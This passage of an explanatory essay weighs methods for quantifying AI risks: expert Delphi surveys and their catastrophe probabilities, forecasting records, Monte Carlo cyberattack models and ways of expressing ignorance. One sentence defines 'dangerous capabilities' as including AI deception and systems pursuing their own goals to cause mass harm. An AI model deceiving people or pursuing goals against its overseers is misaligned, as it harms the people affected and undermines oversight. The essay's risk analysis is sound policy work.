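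Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, argues that analysts should report the chances of different losses without adding caution to their estimates, and let the decision-maker choose how cautious to be. By that standard, CARMA's assessors make part of the decision themselves when they choose the highest estimate. They could fix this by reporting their best estimate as well.

### What 272 experts expected

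In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) made the largest recent attempt to quantify many AI risks at once. They used a Delphi study rather than CARMA's method. In a Delphi study, experts answer a survey anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and held three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

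The study covered 24 risks. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once for "business as usual" and once for a world where governments and companies take "pragmatic" measures against AI risks. These are the five risks with the highest average severity:

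| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities of AI systems, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, accidents or the systems' own goals. "Competitive dynamics" refers to companies and countries releasing unsafe systems as they race to get ahead.

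Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Even with pragmatic measures, no risk fell below 5%. The survey's description of these measures was vague by design, so one expert may have imagined strict licensing and another a voluntary code. The fall from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities is therefore not evidence that any particular policy works.

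The order of the risks also depended on what the experts were asked. Overreliance on AI came twentieth of the 24 risks by severity, but eighth when the experts could choose any three as their top concerns.

### A million deaths or $100 billion

In the survey, a harm counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, the collapse of democracy worldwide, or a total surveillance state, among other outcomes. The survey had ten categories of harm. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts were to use the highest level that any of them reached, according to the survey wording published by the research group MIT FutureTech.

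These outcomes differ greatly in severity. Equating a loss of $100 billion with a million deaths values each death at $100,000. CARMA's scale generally uses $10 million, a hundred times as much. A wave of AI-assisted fraud that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe, as would an epidemic that killed a million people. Readers can't tell how much of the 21.5% refers to each kind of disaster.

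Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that a permanent dictatorship might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that each year. The change left a gap because the level below catastrophic still ends at $10 billion, so an expert who expected a $50 billion loss had no correct answer to choose.

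Some common threshold was probably unavoidable, because experts could hardly have rated each of 24 risks for ten kinds of harm. But a government could ask a smaller group to estimate deaths and financial losses separately for the few risks it cares about most.

### Beliefs, not frequencies

Saeri and colleagues stress that their percentages express "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". When a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on each of 100 days, anyone can check whether it rained on about ten of them. There is no such check for the chance of a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030, because that period happens only once.

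The percentages are also averages, which can hide disagreement. A 20% average could mean that everyone answered 20%, or that a fifth of the experts answered 80% and the rest 5%. The study's experts disagreed most about these worst outcomes. For dangerous capabilities, the 95% confidence interval runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. This range shows how much the average might have changed with a different sample of similar experts. It doesn't account for the possibility that such experts are wrong as a group.

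They might well be. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and each expert rated the risks in their own field. Saeri and colleagues also cite research in which subject experts gave extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters did. (Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events.)

The 18 risks overlap, so they should not be combined as if they were independent. An AI-designed virus, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Saeri and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that a 10% chance of each risk means an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030.

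The chances of each catastrophe can be added to find the average number to expect, whether or not the risks are related. If the panel gives 18 risks at least a 10% chance each of reaching the catastrophic level by late 2030, and the other six at least 5% each, it expects an average of at least 2.1 catastrophes from the 24 risks. There could still easily be none, because an 80% chance of no catastrophes and a 20% chance of ten or eleven would give the same average.

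These figures are hard to reconcile with those from another panel, which answered a different question some months later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts and superforecasters about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups thought that if such an event happens at all, there is about a one in four chance it happens by 2031. Together, the experts' two figures imply a chance of roughly 16% by 2031, which is lower than the chance the Delphi panel gave to a far worse outcome from dangerous capabilities alone.

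The results may differ partly because the Delphi study included harms such as the loss of democracy. The use of averages may also contribute, since a few very worried experts can raise an average without changing the median. Even so, a minister who read only one of these surveys would get a very different picture depending on which one it was.

### Which sectors the experts thought most vulnerable

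Saeri and colleagues also asked the experts to rate how vulnerable 14 sectors of the economy are to each risk, from 1 to 5. Information, finance and national security were rated the most vulnerable. The experts thought the information sector, which includes broadcasting and telecommunications, was extremely exposed to disinformation and loss of privacy. Finance stood out for its vulnerability to fraud and to attacks on AI systems. Health care had a median rating of 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance, while hotels, farming and entertainment mostly had 2 or 3.

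MIT's study summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that many sectors face overlapping risks as AI becomes part of important decisions. This overlap supports sharing some defences between sectors. For example, a bank and a hospital could use the same method to check whether a voice on the phone is real.

The ratings are less useful for finding weak critical structures, because some sectors combine very different organizations. Power and water companies are in the same sector as shops and warehouses, so each expert had to give a single rating to a nuclear power station and a shoe shop. An electricity regulator therefore shouldn't be reassured that utilities are missing from the top three. Courts are similarly grouped with fire departments and waste management agencies.

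### The case for using numbers

Paté-Cornell argues that assessors cannot compare risks rationally if they describe them only in words, even though doing so would avoid these problems. Suppose officials call both a blackout and a payment failure "serious" and must choose between two $1 million projects, each of which reduces one of the risks. They could not tell from that description which project to choose, but they could if they had estimates like these invented ones. The first project would cut the chance of a $1 billion blackout from 2% to 1%, saving an average of $10 million, and the second would cut the chance of a $100 million payment failure from 10% to 5%, saving an average of $5 million.

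Paté-Cornell's other main objection to verbal descriptions is that they usually ignore connections between failures. Someone who calls two backup systems "reliable" may not ask whether the same flood could destroy both. That question is hard to avoid when calculating the chance that both fail, because the analyst has to multiply the chance that one fails by the chance that the other fails *given that the first has failed*.

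Analysts can estimate how likely an event is even if it has never happened. They can use Bayesian probability, which measures how strongly the available evidence supports a claim and changes as new evidence arrives. The first analysts of nuclear power stations had few records from the stations themselves, so they used data from similar parts in US Navy submarine reactors. Someone assessing an AI system that controls a power grid could likewise start with data on failures of older control software.

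According to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, nuclear regulators originally argued that even the worst reactor accident would do essentially no harm, because physical barriers would contain the radiation. In 1966, experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach those barriers. Regulators then had to argue that such an accident was very improbable, which required estimating its probability. AI developers who admit that their systems could help someone attack a power grid, but consider it unlikely, are in a similar position.

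AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes the opposite case. It points out that if its two authors predicted an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would rightly ask for evidence instead of preparing for the aliens, because a probability has no authority of its own. This is a strong objection to basing laws on estimates of human extinction, which has no precedent, but a weaker one for harms that resemble events people have already counted, such as break-ins at hospitals.

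### Models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are among the harms best suited to numerical estimates, because they happen often enough for people to keep statistics. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine models of different attacks, each at three levels of AI capability. The models combine four risk factors to estimate annual damage.

As a simplified example of such a model, suppose 10 gangs each make 20 attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. Victims lose a total of $20 million a year. If AI doubles the success rate, their losses rise to $40 million.

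All four numbers are uncertain. If each could be as low as half its estimate or as high as twice it, the $20 million could be anything from $1.25 million to $320 million. All four are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction, so the researchers use the Monte Carlo method. A computer picks a random value for each factor from the range the experts consider plausible, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times. The results show which totals are common and which are rare.

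The uncertainty grew in almost every model as the AI became more capable, which is a problem because governments most need good estimates for the most capable systems. The four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so learning the true value of any one of them would not have made the total precise.

It isn't clear that breaking a risk into many narrow estimates produces better answers than asking experts a simple question. In a comment on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a reader guessed that cybersecurity experts would do better if asked directly how much damage to expect from a new model each year than if asked, for instance, whether a particular gang could carry out a particular technique with a model of a particular skill. Paté-Cornell's advice supports breaking up the problem, since it limits experts to the parts they know. A power engineer, for example, can estimate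 how long a blackout would last without knowing anything about criminals.

Researchers could compare two ways of forecasting harm using the FBI's published figures for cybercrime losses. Each year, one group of experts could forecast the next year's total directly while another estimated the steps that lead to losses and combined them. After a few years, it would be fairly clear which group was closer. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses in 2025, about twice as much as in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly.

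### Separating evidence from ignorance

Lohn thinks that a single probability is the wrong answer when people know very little, and explains why with a die. You have seen three of its six sides. One has a star and two are blank. You could reasonably give three different numbers for the next roll:

- Belief is 1/6, because you know that one side has a star.
- Plausibility is 4/6, because only two sides are certainly blank.
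- Probability is 1/3, if you assume that the hidden sides are like those you have seen.

Lohn suggests that experts divide their confidence into three parts that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the die, these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The probability of 1/3 comes from leaving out ignorance and dividing the first part by the sum of the first two.

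Experts can give the same probability while knowing very different amounts. Suppose one expert has strong evidence and thinks it points mostly towards safety, so she assigns 0.25 to catastrophe, 0.75 to safety and 0 to uncertainty. Another knows almost nothing and assigns 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. Both give a probability of 25%, but the plausibility of a catastrophe, which includes the uncertain share, is 0.25 for the first expert and 0.997 for the second. A government should probably act on the evidence in the first case and pay for more research in the second. The Delphi study's 21.5% could reflect either kind of answer, because nobody asked the experts how much they thought they knew.

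Lohn proposes that officials ask how strong the evidence is that a harm will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Asking both questions would improve almost any discussion of AI risk and take very little effort. Experts would still have to rely on guesswork to estimate how much they don't know. A minister who has to decide before more research is done would also get little help from a belief of 0.001 and a plausibility of 0.997.

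*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) describes the simpler option of giving a range. An evaluator might report a 25% to 50% chance that a model will produce inaccurate information, rather than a 40% chance. Evaluators can also note the strength of their knowledge, so that readers can tell whether a range comes from thousands of tests or from a short discussion.

### The record of AI forecasts

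Forecasts of harm are hard to check, but many forecasts of AI progress can already be compared with what happened. In 2022, a forecasting contest called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked superforecasters and AI experts when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for top high school students.

Superforecasters estimated about a 2% chance that AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts estimated about 9%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that score in July 2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off.

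Superforecasters tend to give lower chances of disaster, which is one reason to distrust the Delphi panel. The miss slightly weakens that reason, though one question is a small sample. If the superforecasters' low estimates depend on slow progress in AI, those estimates need revising. But a forecaster who predicts progress correctly can still misjudge the harm. For instance, better AI might help defenders repair software faster, or a frightening accident might lead to strict laws. Nobody has a comparable record of forecasting AI catastrophes.

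### When a rough estimate is enough

Some decisions don't require a precise probability. In the power station example, suppose the assessor replaces each figure with a range: 0.3 to 0.7 that the capability exists, 0.03 to 0.3 that criminals misuse it, and 0.005 to 0.08 that the deadly blackout follows. Multiplying the low ends gives a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and multiplying the high ends gives about 1 in 60. With that range, the risk level in CARMA's table could be anywhere from 3 to 6.

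Suppose the blackout would cost $7 billion, and the government is considering several measures that would each prevent it. A measure is worth buying if it costs less than the chance of the blackout multiplied by $7 billion, which is about $315,000 at the low end of the range and $118 million at the high end. A $100,000 rehearsal is worth paying for even at the low end, and a $200 million control centre is too expensive even at the high end, unless it has other benefits. A $7 million set of spare parts is worth buying only if the chance is above 1 in 1,000, so better evidence about the chance would help with that decision.
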